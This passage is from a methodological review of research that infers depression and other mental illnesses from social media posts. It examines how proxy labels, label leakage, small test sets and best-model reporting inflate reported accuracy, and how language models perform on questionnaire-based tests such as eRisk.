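Parapar and colleagues' other criticisms include that ERDE's penalty for delay rises too abruptly and that even a perfect system does not score exactly 0. Since 2019 eRisk has therefore also reported a latency-weighted F1, which multiplies F1 by a speed factor that falls gradually as the median number of messages before a correct alarm rises. The factor is 0.97 at a median of 8 messages and 0.77 at a median of 60, whereas under ERDE50 an alarm at message 60 counts as a complete miss.

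Chiu's system raises an alarm only after three high readings in a row, so that a single bad day doesn't trigger one. A small second network computes each reading from the current probability, the latest change in that probability, its highest value so far, the amount of text and the number of rounds. On the official test, this version's correct alarms typically came in the eighth of 500 rounds.

Both measures count messages, so "early" means after reading only a few messages, not early in the illness. In Losada and Crestani's collection, some users had been diagnosed that week and others years before, and most of the text from the second group was written after the diagnosis. A system can therefore get the top score for speed by flagging someone on the eighth message, even if a doctor diagnosed that person with depression three years earlier.

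## Do the training labels show who is ill?

A model learns to reproduce its labels. If the labels record who posts in a depression forum, a perfect score means the model can find people who post in depression forums, whether or not they are depressed. Psychologists say a measure has construct validity when it measures what researchers use it to measure. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 33 of their 75 studies took their first set of labels at face value, and that none discussed which kind of label would be valid for the condition.

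### What each kind of label records

| Label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posting in a forum or following an account | Interest in the subject | Includes relatives, clinicians and campaigners |
| Declared diagnosis | A public statement about a diagnosis | The diagnosis may be old, doubtful or a joke |
| Annotator's judgement | What a post seems to express | The reader cannot question the writer |
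| Questionnaire | Recent symptoms, as the person reports them | Other conditions can cause the same symptoms |
| Medical record | A diagnosis that a clinician entered | Misses people who never sought care |
| Clinical interview | Symptoms, their duration and their effects, as an interviewer judges them | Slow and expensive |

Most researchers use the labels in the top half of the table. Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, found 59 new datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Twenty used declared diagnoses, 18 used manual annotation, and only six used questionnaires or medical records.

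Labels based on declared diagnoses can be very accurate records of what people wrote. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) describes a Twitter collection in which a licensed clinical psychologist checked 500 tweets and found 99.2% correctly labelled. But the label meant only that the tweet disclosed a diagnosis, not that the writer was ill at the time or that a doctor would have confirmed the diagnosis.

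Farruque, Goebel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text*, examined users' declarations of a depression diagnosis in a widely used Twitter benchmark from 2017. They excluded sarcasm, song lyrics and statements in which users doubted their own diagnosis, then kept only users who described the diagnosis as recent. About 20% of the users remained. The rest may well include people with long-standing depression, but the label doesn't show which users they are. Even a sincere statement is imperfect evidence. Research cited by Shani and Stade found that people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with clinical interviews.

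Annotators have a different problem, since they must infer a state of mind from a text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to upload 729 of their own posts and select the emotions each one expressed. Six other people then judged each post. The researchers compared the majority verdict with the writer's own answer using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 for individual emotions. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better. Five language models from 2024 outperformed the human readers on most emotions, but their agreement with the writers was still low to fair.

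Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. PRIMATE is a set of 2,003 Reddit posts in which crowd workers marked the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, with a reported agreement of 0.85 after mental health professionals intervened. For *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, 2024), a clinical psychology intern re-marked 170 of the posts for loss of interest or pleasure, one of the two core symptoms of depression. Her labels barely agreed with the originals, with a kappa of 0.09 when she counted any mention of the symptom and 0.03 when she required clear evidence. She found clear evidence in 9% of the posts originally marked as showing the symptom. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else. The 170 posts were harder than average because the team chose ones that a model had got wrong, and a second clinician might have disagreed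 with the intern. Still, errors on this scale would mean that a model trained on PRIMATE learns something other than loss of interest.

### A test on diagnosed patients

The most direct test of proxy labels concerns schizophrenia, a disorder that can involve hallucinations, delusions and disorganised thinking. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained four models, each on a different group of people whom they counted as having the disorder:

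- **Followers:** 861 Twitter users who followed the account of a US support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers. Earlier researchers had used a similar label.
- **Self-reports:** 412 Twitter users who had stated that they had a diagnosis.
- **Appraised self-reports:** 153 Twitter users whose statements psychiatrists judged to be genuine after reading the ten posts before and the ten after.
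- **Patients:** 68 people whom clinicians had diagnosed using established tools, including the SCID, and who donated their Facebook or Twitter archives.

The comparison groups for the first three models were Twitter users who had never mentioned schizophrenia, matched on how much they posted and how many accounts they followed or were followed by. The comparison group for the patient model was 46 healthy volunteers who had undergone psychiatric screening. All four models relied on common words and phrases and on LIWC categories.

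The team first tested each of the four models by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on most of a dataset and testing it on the rest. They then tested all four on the same 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers, none of whom had been in the training data.

| Training group | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and volunteers | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
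| Followers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reports | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-reports | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The follower model had the best score in cross-validation but did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and means that it gave the healthy volunteer a higher score than the patient in four out of five pairs. Its scores therefore reflected a real difference between the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

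The follower model's weights suggest that it learned to recognise the language of campaigners and support workers, many of whom follow support organisations. "Mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks" were among the terms that counted most strongly towards schizophrenia, while "stigma" counted less strongly. The patients seldom used such words. The model wrongly flagged one healthy volunteer who had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. It also missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing counted as a sign of health. "I'm" counted against schizophrenia in the follower model and, very slightly, towards it in the patient model.

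The psychiatrists' appraisal removed only some of these errors. The model trained on the appraised labels still flagged a volunteer who used words such as "creepy" and "hell" in casual conversation and when discussing pop culture, and it missed a patient who mostly posted about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the proxy models had learned the language of people who talk openly about schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter, which their patients did not do.

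The test included only 20 patients and nine volunteers. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.28 to 0.74 for the appraised model's AUC and 0.15 to 0.61 for the self-report model's, so it's unclear whether the appraisal helped. The follower model more clearly failed, since its whole range is below 0.4.

A more serious problem is that the proxy models were trained only on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook, so only the patient model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The researchers tried to rule out a platform effect by comparing the word vectors of Facebook and Twitter text, and found similarities of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. But the follower model failed even though the followers' tweets had a similarity of 0.91 to the patients' posts on a related measure, so high similarity is weak evidence against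 a platform effect.

Patients were also more likely than volunteers to have donated Facebook data (about 83% compared with 58%). A model given only each person's platform could reach an AUC of about 0.62 in the full sample, so this difference may account for part of the patient model's 0.82. The study shows that proxy models with excellent test scores can fail on patients, but it can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the platform. It also covers only one disorder, and the gap could be much larger or smaller for depression.

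### When the label leaks into the text

A model can also score well by detecting traces of how researchers chose the groups. The 2017 Twitter benchmark that Farruque and colleagues examined is an extreme case. Its curators chose control users who had never tweeted the letters "depress" and left the other group's declarations of depression in the data, so searching for those letters would separate the groups almost perfectly. The control tweets also all dated from December 2016, while the other group's spanned 2009 to 2016, so references to that month's news could help a model.

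Label leakage is harder to notice when a post's topic reveals its label. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) combined posts from forums on depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and other conditions with control posts from forums on politics, sports, bicycle touring and confidence. The best model reached an F1 of 99.54%. But a model could achieve most of that score by detecting whether a post is about mental health, without detecting anything about the writer's condition. It could also use links, which appeared in 26% of control posts and 3% of mental health posts.

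Hasan and Saquer argue that drawing controls from several subjects prevents the model from relying on topic. This variety does stop the model from associating healthy people with a single subject, such as bicycles. But the model can still separate the two groups by whether a post is about mental health, because hardly any of the control posts are. Human checks on the labels have the same weakness, because the annotators also sorted posts by topic. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with kappa above 0.94, but they were following instructions to mark a post as "mental disorder" if it explicitly mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, and as "control" if it was about something else.

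The model did nearly as well, with an F1 of 95.96%, on forums it had not seen in training. These included forums on borderline personality disorder and social anxiety, with travel and geopolitics as controls, so the same shortcut would have worked. Hasan and Saquer also removed everyone who had posted in both kinds of forum to keep the groups clean, which excluded the most informative people, such as a cyclist with depression. A harder test would be to predict from posts in a cycling forum which writers also post about their depression elsewhere.

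Duplicated text can inflate scores too. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) used 262,276 Reddit entries on anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, labelled by the forum they came from. Of these, 113,081 were altered versions of other posts. After a random split, half of the test entries came from the same original post as a training entry, so a model could score well by recognising posts it had already seen. The paper cites a study by Hammad and Rababah in which keeping all versions of a post on the same side of the split, and duplicating examples only in the training data, lowered the average F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

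Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, found that the source of the labels affects which features are useful. Human readers labelled one set of tweets by judging whether each expressed distress. In another set, every tweet by someone who had declared a diagnosis counted as positive. A model using 154 measures of writing style had an F1 of 0.70 on the first set and 0.50 on the second. Adding short letter sequences, which capture vocabulary, lowered the first score to 0.62 and raised the second to 0.57. One of Hassan's robustness checks, which shuffled the comparison between label sources, did not reach statistical significance. The study also concerned distress rather than any diagnosis.

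Better comparison groups reduce these problems. According to *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), the data for the 2015 CLPsych task include controls matched to the depressed users on estimated age and gender, and a team of clinical and computational researchers reviewed the declarations by hand. Farruque and colleagues used a version without the declarations. Even so, nobody had assessed the controls' mental health. If 5% of them had depression, in line with WHO's estimate for all adults, a control group of 475 would include about 24 people with depression.

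Training data with no ordinary posts cause a different failure. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a classifier trained only on sentences containing symptoms. Its average F1 was about 0.9 on test sentences of the same kind, but on real tweets it assigned depressive symptoms to sports banter with high confidence.

### What clinicians can mark in a post

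Several datasets published in 2025 take their labels from experts instead of forum names. For *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025), a licensed psychologist read 1,484 Reddit posts, marked each sentence that supported or contradicted one of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and gave a short reason for each label. Three other experts had already labelled sentences from these posts for BDI-II symptoms. The psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 posts. Depressed mood was the most common symptom, with 328 occurrences. Agitated or slowed movement was the rarest, with 35, which is unsurprising because other people have to observe it.

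These labels are much harder to predict than forum names. The best of Bao and colleagues' four models had an F1 of 0.54. Part of the difference from Hasan and Saquer's 99% comes from having far fewer examples and nine symptoms to tell apart. But a model also can't identify a specific symptom just by recognising that a post is about mental health.

We mostly don't know how far experts agree on such labels. One psychologist made the final decisions for ReDSM5, so there are no decisions by a second expert to compare them with. Bolegave and Bhattacharya give no agreement figure for their 1,017 posts and acknowledge that the annotations are subjective. They also added hopelessness, social withdrawal and sensitivity to rejection to the DSM's nine symptoms. *CNSocialDepress* (2025), a Chinese dataset, reports no conventional agreement score because psychologists revised its guidelines as the work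 went on.

For *ReDepress* (2025), three clinical psychologists judged whether users had recovered from depression and then relapsed, typically from ten to twenty posts per person. They classified 83 users as having relapsed and 121 as not, and left four undecided because they could not agree. This goes further than marking symptoms because it follows each person over time. But the psychologists had only the posts, and someone who stops writing about depression may not have recovered.

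An expert who finds a symptom in a post has not diagnosed its author. A diagnosis requires five symptoms within the same two weeks, and the average post in ReDSM5 contains fewer than two. Adding up symptoms from posts written months apart doesn't meet that requirement. The expert also can't ask about sleep if the person who wrote the post didn't mention it. Expert datasets can also inherit the weaknesses of proxy labels. *CNSocialDepress* took its 116 depressed users from SWDD, a collection of Weibo users who had declared a diagnosis. Li and colleagues later audited SWDD, found errors in its self-report labels and corrected them user by user.

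Expertise can improve the reading of a text without establishing the writer's diagnosis. In Ernala and colleagues' study, psychiatrists agreed closely on which declarations were genuine and which were noise (kappa 0.81), but the model trained on their judgements ranked real patients no better than chance.

### The case for proxy labels

Proxy labels are easier to collect than questionnaire or interview results. Researchers can collect declared diagnoses from hundreds of thousands of users, whereas few people agree to fill in a questionnaire and share their posts. Interviews require trained staff, and studies of people at risk need a plan for responding if a participant is in danger. Proxy labels also spare patients from completing questionnaires or interviews, but researchers use their posts without asking permission.

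Clinical samples are also biased. Ernala and colleagues' patients were all in treatment within one health system and its partners, and all had agreed to hand over their archives. Proxy labels can include people who have never seen a clinician, the people screening is supposed to reach.

There is also a statistical argument that imperfect labels are good enough. Let a be the share of people in the labelled group who have the disorder, and b the share in the comparison group. Suppose the labelling errors are random, so that people with the disorder write in the same way in both groups, and so do people without it. Then:

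AUC against the labels = 0.5 + (a − b) × (AUC against the disorder − 0.5)

If 60% of the people labelled ill have the disorder, and 5% of those labelled healthy also have it, a model with an AUC of 0.80 against the disorder will have an AUC of about 0.67 against the labels. The faulty labels make the model look worse than it is, but with enough data it can still learn the right pattern.

But by the same formula, even a perfect detector of the disorder would score no more than 0.78 with these labels. Any model that scores higher must be using some other difference between the groups. For the follower model to reach 0.95 by detecting schizophrenia alone, at least nine in ten followers of the support organisation would need to have the disorder, which is hard to believe because the account also serves carers. A very high score against a doubtful label is therefore a reason to suspect that the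 model is detecting something besides the disorder.

Collecting more data does not correct systematic errors. If campaigners make up half of a labelled group of 1,000, they will probably make up about half of a group of 100,000 collected in the same way, and the model will learn their vocabulary more precisely. The followers were the largest of Ernala and colleagues' four training groups.

Proxy labels are better suited to questions about the behaviour they record, such as how people disclose a diagnosis or ask for support. Ernala and colleagues suggest that the labels could also help researchers find people to invite into clinical studies. For researchers who can't interview everyone, Shani and Stade recommend improving the measure one step at a time, for example by checking the proxy against a clinical assessment in a subsample. The subsample need not be very large. Interviewing 200 randomly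 chosen members of a labelled group of 100,000 would estimate the share of the group with the disorder to within about seven percentage points, provided that those who agreed to an interview were similar to those who refused.

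## How accurately do posts reveal depression?

Researchers can measure how well a model detects depression only if they know who has it from a source other than the posts, such as a medical record, a validated questionnaire or an interview. In studies with such a source, models have typically reached an AUC of around 0.7 or somewhat higher. Studies that rely on proxy labels often report results equivalent to an AUC above 0.9.

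### Facebook posts and medical records

Eichstaedt and colleagues did an early study of this kind at the emergency department of a large city hospital. Over 26 months they approached 11,224 patients. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media data, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook and share their posts. The records of 176 contained a diagnosis code for depression. The researchers kept the 114 who had written at least 500 words before the first such code and compared each with five randomly chosen patients who had no depression code, using only posts the six had written before the date of that first code.

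The main model combined 200 LDA topics with single words and two-word phrases. The researchers also tested other kinds of information separately:

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Topics, words and phrases | 0.69 |
| Topics alone | 0.65 |
| Length and frequency of posts | 0.59 |
| Age, gender and race | 0.57 |
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.54 |

Adding the other information to the main model made little difference. Posting times alone were almost useless, even though insomnia is a symptom of depression and earlier Twitter research had found that depressed users posted more at night.

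To test how early the signs appear, the researchers used the 307 patients (56 with a depression code) who had written at least 20 words in each of seven six-month windows. The AUC was 0.72 with posts from the last six months before the code and 0.62 with posts from three to nine months before it. The researchers describe the lower result as a minimal prediction about three months ahead. With so few patients, the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.64 to 0.80 for the higher figure, so it is not good evidence that recent posts work better than the full history, which gave 0.69 in the larger group.

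"Ahead" here means before a diagnosis appears in the medical record. A doctor may first record a diagnosis long after the symptoms began, so some patients were probably describing an illness they already had. The researchers also acknowledge that a code may record only that a patient mentioned a history of depression. The study therefore bears on two of the four claims a flag can represent, that a person has a disorder now and that something will happen to them later, but it can't settle either.

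The choice of comparison patients could have raised or lowered the AUC. The researchers left out 40 people who had only related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, and 36 who had taken antidepressants but had no depression code. A real screening programme would have to classify these people, who would probably be among the hardest cases. But some of the remaining comparison patients surely had depression that no doctor had recorded, and the scoring counted high rankings for them as errors.

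When Eichstaedt and colleagues repeated their analysis with equal numbers of patients with and without depression, the F1 was 0.66. Two earlier Twitter studies that used questionnaires had similar results. De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues reported 0.68 in 2013, and Reece, Reagan and colleagues reported 0.65 in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* (2017), which studied 105 people with depression and 99 without. The three teams used different platforms, methods and standards, so their agreement is some reason to trust the general level of accuracy.

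### The claim to match screening questionnaires

Eichstaedt and colleagues wrote that their model roughly matched the accuracy of "screening surveys benchmarked against medical records". The last four words matter a good deal, but they are often left out. For example, in the summary of a Stanford HAI policy brief, *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media* (2021), Eichstaedt told policymakers that such prediction "is capable of matching the accuracy of traditional screening surveys".

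The Facebook users were not given a questionnaire, so the comparison figures came from a 2011 study by Noyes and colleagues of 1,551 elderly people covered by Medicare, a US public insurance programme. Noyes and colleagues had treated a screening instrument as the standard and measured how well insurance claims agreed with it. Eichstaedt and colleagues did the reverse, treating the diagnosis codes in the claims as the standard and calculating how well the screening instruments agreed with them.

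The two groups were very different, since the Facebook users were 30 on average. The two instruments were the Geriatric Depression Scale, which is designed for older people, and the depression module of the MINI; neither was the PHQ-9.

Diagnosis codes are also a poor standard for judging a questionnaire, because doctors miss many cases. Suppose 20 of 100 people have depression and doctors have recorded it in 10 of them. A perfect questionnaire would flag all 20, but a researcher relying on the codes would count half of those flags as false alarms. If some of the 10 recorded patients had since recovered, the questionnaire would also appear to miss cases. A Facebook model can therefore match a questionnaire on this test without being nearly as good at finding people who are ill.

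If a model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without depression, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 64%. The PHQ-9 reaches about 85% on both when checked against interviews. In the earlier example of 100 people, such a model would correctly flag about six of the ten with depression and wrongly flag about 33 others, more than twice as many as the PHQ-9. This comparison is unfair to the Facebook model because errors in the medical codes lowered its AUC. A fair comparison would test a questionnaire and a social media model on the same people and check both against clinical interviews.

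In a similar comparison, Reece and colleagues wrote that their models compared favourably with general practitioners' average success in diagnosing depression, but the doctors' figures came from a separate population.

### Averages over many studies

Results vary most with the label each study used for depression. Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, combined 36 studies published between 2013 and 2023 and converted each result into a correlation, r, which is 0 when the model's output has no relation to depression and 1 when the relation is perfect. The last column below gives the averages as approximate AUCs, assuming equal numbers of people with and without depression and bell-shaped scores.

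| Studies | Number | Pooled r | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 0.630 | 0.87 |
| With a validated measure or diagnostic criteria | 16 | 0.472 | 0.78 |
| Without one | 20 | 0.722 | 0.93 |
| On private platforms, such as Facebook | 5 | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| On public platforms, such as Twitter | 28 | 0.674 | 0.90 |

The 20 studies without a validated measure relied on statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" or didn't report how they measured depression. Their models looked much better than those in the other studies, whereas random labelling errors would have made them look worse. The most likely explanation is that many of the models detected whatever separated the labelled groups, as the proxy models for schizophrenia did in Ernala and colleagues' study.

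The difference between private and public platforms may largely reflect whether studies used questionnaires to measure depression. Researchers can download public tweets without contacting anyone, but they have to recruit people to get private Facebook posts, and can then give them a questionnaire. Phiri and colleagues tested the two factors separately, so their analysis can't show how much each contributes. The average correlation (r) for private platforms is also based on only five studies, with a 95% range of 0.166 to 0.540.

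Deep learning appeared to outperform simpler methods (0.719 compared with 0.584). This comparison has the same weakness, because deep networks need large training sets, which are easiest to build with proxy labels.

The overall figure of 0.630 is not a useful estimate for any particular system. I², the percentage of variation between results beyond what chance in sampling would produce, was 99.996%. Very large studies push I² up because chance has little effect on them, but the results also differed widely in practical terms, so the average depends heavily on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to publish.

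It is probably also too high, because where a study compared several algorithms, Phiri and colleagues used the best result. Suppose a team tests ten equally good models, and each estimate of AUC has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.06 too high by chance. The bias is smaller when the models make similar errors, as models tested on the same people tend to do.

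Phiri and colleagues also had to exclude 90 of the 152 papers they read in full because these lacked the numbers needed to calculate an effect, and they did not rate the quality of the rest. Two statistical tests failed to find publication bias, though one came close to the conventional threshold for significance (P = .058). Phiri and colleagues report this as confirmation that there was no bias, which the tests cannot establish.

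### Posts, people and severity

A later meta-analysis makes the field look more accurate still, until its results are broken down by task. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, covered 67 studies published between January 2022 and March 2025. Their pooled r for 2022 to 2024 was 0.80. The averages for particular tasks were:

| Task | Average r |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a post shows depression | 0.75 |
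| Deciding whether a person has depression | 0.53 |
| Estimating how severe a person's depression is | 0.25 |

The headline figure is higher than all three, probably because Tang and colleagues calculated it from only the best model in each study but averaged over more models for the breakdown. An r of 0.25 means the estimates account for about 6% of the variation in severity.

About 79% of the studies worked with single posts. This is the easiest of the three tasks and the furthest from a diagnosis, since annotators can label a post by reading it. Human annotators supplied 76.5% of all labels, while 10.3% came from questionnaires and 7.4% from clinical assessments or medical records.

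Tang and colleagues report that models trained on questionnaire or clinical labels did significantly worse than models trained on annotators' labels. But the t value they give for this difference, −0.12, is far too small to be significant, and may actually be a regression coefficient. Phiri and colleagues did find a difference in the same direction.

Models published in 2024 were more accurate than those from 2022 and 2023, with an r about 0.16 higher even after Tang and colleagues adjusted for the type of task. The gain was largest for yes-or-no judgements about single posts, and it shrank when the team added the studies from early 2025.

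As a remedy, they propose judging models on six things besides a single accuracy score:

- lawful and ethical use of data
- open reporting
- performance on other platforms and in other years
- stability of scores over several weeks
- error against PHQ-9 scores and DSM-5 symptoms
- explanations that clinicians find plausible

Few published studies could supply the evidence. Only four of the 67 attempted to predict how a person's symptoms would develop, and only three used any method for explaining a model's output. Just 27.4% of the model results included both a sample size and enough detail to calculate a common measure of accuracy. Tang and colleagues do not score any existing model on the six proposed criteria or say how far a model's estimate can differ from a PHQ-9 score and still be acceptable.

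### Errors in building and testing the models

Some of the reported accuracy comes from poor testing, which better labels would not fix. Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, examined 47 studies for sources of bias.

Eight of the 47 studies (17%) did not adequately separate training data from test data, or did not report how they did so. Only 13 studies (27.7%) tuned the settings of every model they compared. These settings, such as the strength of the ridge penalty in a regression, affect how closely a model fits its training data. In one study, the researchers tuned their preferred regression but left a competing method on its default settings, so the regression's better performance is weak evidence that it is the better method. Such comparisons are one reason to be cautious about claims that a new system outperforms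 older ones.

Cao and colleagues judged that 35 studies (74.5%) used measures suited to data in which depression is uncommon, such as F1 or AUC. Several of the others relied on accuracy. Only 11 studies explicitly handled negation, and 27 neither did so nor used a model that accounts for context.

About 80% of the studies drew their samples by convenience or keyword search, and none had a sample that represented social media users in general. The next section covers how much accuracy models lose in new groups.

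The review lists ten questions for judging a study, but none covers how the researchers established who had depression. A study could do well on all ten even if its only evidence of depression was the name of the Reddit forum where someone posted.

### Interviews, messages and other text

In their review, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues left out studies that used only social media text, arguing that many of them use the same text both to define depression and to predict it. The review, with searches up to September 2025, covers interviews, answers to open questions, text messages and therapy conversations. Every study had a formal measure of depression, such as a questionnaire or diagnosis, so the review gives a rough idea of what language can reveal when depression is measured better.

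The pooled AUC was 0.79 in 14 studies that reported one, with a 95% range of 0.70 to 0.85. Pooled accuracy was 80% in 43 studies. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 71% in the 16 studies where it could be calculated.

Accuracy can be very misleading when few people in a sample have depression. In one extreme case, De Hond and colleagues tried to detect depression from emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their care teams. Only 127 of the patients had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The model was right about 92.5% of the time, but a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 97% of the time. The model found just 13% of the patients with depression, and its AUC was 0.54.

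The source of the text made more difference than the type of model. Pooled accuracy was 84% for clinical interviews, 75% for open-ended questions and 70% for conversations with therapists, though only two studies covered the last of these. An interviewer may ask directly about mood and sleep, so the transcript often contains the answers that a questionnaire would have collected. People rarely cover their symptoms so completely in posts. Text messages are a closer match, and in a study by Liu and colleagues of messages from 219 people, the AUC against the eight-item PHQ-8 was 0.72. (The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts.)

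Transformers and traditional classifiers both had a pooled accuracy of 81%. Fisher and colleagues suggest there may be a ceiling on performance because short texts contain too little information. They also give other possible reasons, including small datasets and poor fine-tuning.

Fisher and colleagues also took the best model from each study, so their averages may be too high for the same reason as Phiri and colleagues'. The evidence is also narrow, because 73 of the 129 results in the wider review came from one collection of interviews and its extensions, in which a virtual interviewer spoke to at most 275 people. The researchers used one result per dataset in their averages to avoid counting the same people repeatedly.

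### Depression or distress in general?

A model that can distinguish people with depression from healthy people may not be able to distinguish depression from other disorders. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*. They recruited 1,006 Twitter users who completed questionnaires about depression and eight other aspects of mental health. They then trained a regression to estimate depression severity from tweets and tested it on the 30% of participants they had held back. Its predictions were weak and not specific to depression.

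Studies of other kinds of text in Fisher and colleagues' review had similar results. Tao and colleagues used ChatGPT to distinguish 64 people with depression from 75 with anxiety, using conversations about daily activities. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "anxiety". Oh and colleagues built a model from psychiatric interviews with 60 patients who had depression and 17 who had other psychiatric illnesses. It identified 96% of the patients with depression, but its specificity was 25%, so it also flagged most of the patients with other illnesses. The specificity is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 patients.

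Mistaking another disorder for depression may not matter much in a general check on wellbeing, because someone with severe anxiety could also benefit from help. It does matter if a system reports that a person has depression. The mistake is hard to detect with most benchmarks because they compare people with depression against people who show no sign of any disorder.

### Do newer language models do better?

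The eRisk competition is one of the few direct tests of how accurately posts reveal depression. In its 2020 and 2021 rounds, Reddit users filled in the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), and systems predicted each user's answers from their posting history. The total score falls into one of four bands: minimal (0 to 13), mild (14 to 19), moderate (20 to 28) or severe (29 to 63).

In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on both rounds. In their system, a model first summarises the user's habits and ways of expressing themselves. The system then uses several differently worded searches to retrieve up to 25 relevant posts for each questionnaire item, and the model separates direct from indirect evidence before choosing a score. The researchers compared this system with older methods, including one from 2023 that matches a user's posts against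 hand-labelled sentences.

| Method | Users in the right band, 2020 | Users in the right band, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 matching method | 50% | 51% |
| New system with GPT-5.2 | 40% | 48% |
| New system with Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36% | 52% |
| New system with a small open model (8 billion parameters) | 36% | 45% |

The new system did no better than the 2023 method in one round and about the same in the other. It needs no training for the task, but even its best results put about half of the users in the wrong band. In its best runs for each round, the estimated total was off by about 10 points on average, while the mild band is only six points wide. It got 43% of individual answers exactly right in 2020, compared with 39% for the older methods, and both got 35% in 2021.

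The choice of language model mattered less than the procedure used with it. In the 2021 round, an earlier prompting method placed 16% of users in the right band with GPT-5.2, but 35% with the small open model. Most of the models tended to answer 0 or 1, while the smaller ones gave more 1s and 2s. Xu and colleagues note that these higher answers may bring the small models' totals closer to the truth even though their individual answers are worse. They also warn that their system may underestimate severe depression, so it could miss some of those who most need help.

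These tests are too small to detect modest progress. The published percentages imply only 70 users in the first round and 80 in the second, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points. The 2021 percentages for the new system mostly fit a group of 71 users, while those for the older methods fit 80, so the two sets of results may not cover the same people. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

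Even a full interview may not produce a stable rating. For *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), researchers gave language models the participant's side of an interview and had them complete the PHQ-8. One version of the instructions allowed only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported, and another called for every available cue, including tone and what the participant avoided talking about. The conclusion in the title is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a model's rating as a clinical score, because changing the model could change a person's apparent severity even if the person had not changed.

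The 2026 eRisk round seems to show better results, but it tested systems on 20 simulated personas instead of people. Each persona was a language model trained to imitate someone with a particular BDI-II score, and the systems had to talk with it without asking directly about depression. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) lists the best runs of five teams, which put 45% to 55% of the personas in the right severity band. Gong and Guecha's own best run was off by about six points on average, but two versions of their system gave scores of 28 and 20 to a persona whose true score was 6. Another persona denied being hard on itself in one conversation and said the opposite in the next. A good result in this task shows that one language model can infer the score another was trained to imitate, but people with depression may talk quite differently.

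Much of the clearer progress is on benchmarks that label the text of posts. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) reports that a language model without task-specific training did poorly at placing posts on a four-level severity scale, while classifiers trained on the dataset's own labels were accurate and consistent. Those classifiers may have learned to recognise severity or just how the dataset's creators assigned the levels. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine language models on a dataset of emotions in posts. It also builds a severity index from eight emotions, inspired by the PHQ-9 and BDI-II depression questionnaires, and applies it to 469,692 Reddit posts. The index still needs testing against people's answers to such a questionnaire.

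So far, newer models have raised benchmark scores more clearly than they have improved agreement with questionnaires, possibly because many posts don't contain the answers. A better model can detect sarcasm that an older one missed, but it can't infer how someone slept if their sleep didn't affect anything they wrote. Alternatively, better models may have already improved agreement, but the test groups are too small to show it.

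Larger datasets with validated measures could help decide between these explanations. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) used PHQ-9 scores from 3,953 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who completed the questionnaire before their first conversation. It held out 422 of them for testing, several times as many as in either eRisk round. But people who open a mental health app expect to talk about how they feel, so accuracy would probably be higher on their conversations than on ordinary posts.

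## Does a model work for people it was not trained on?

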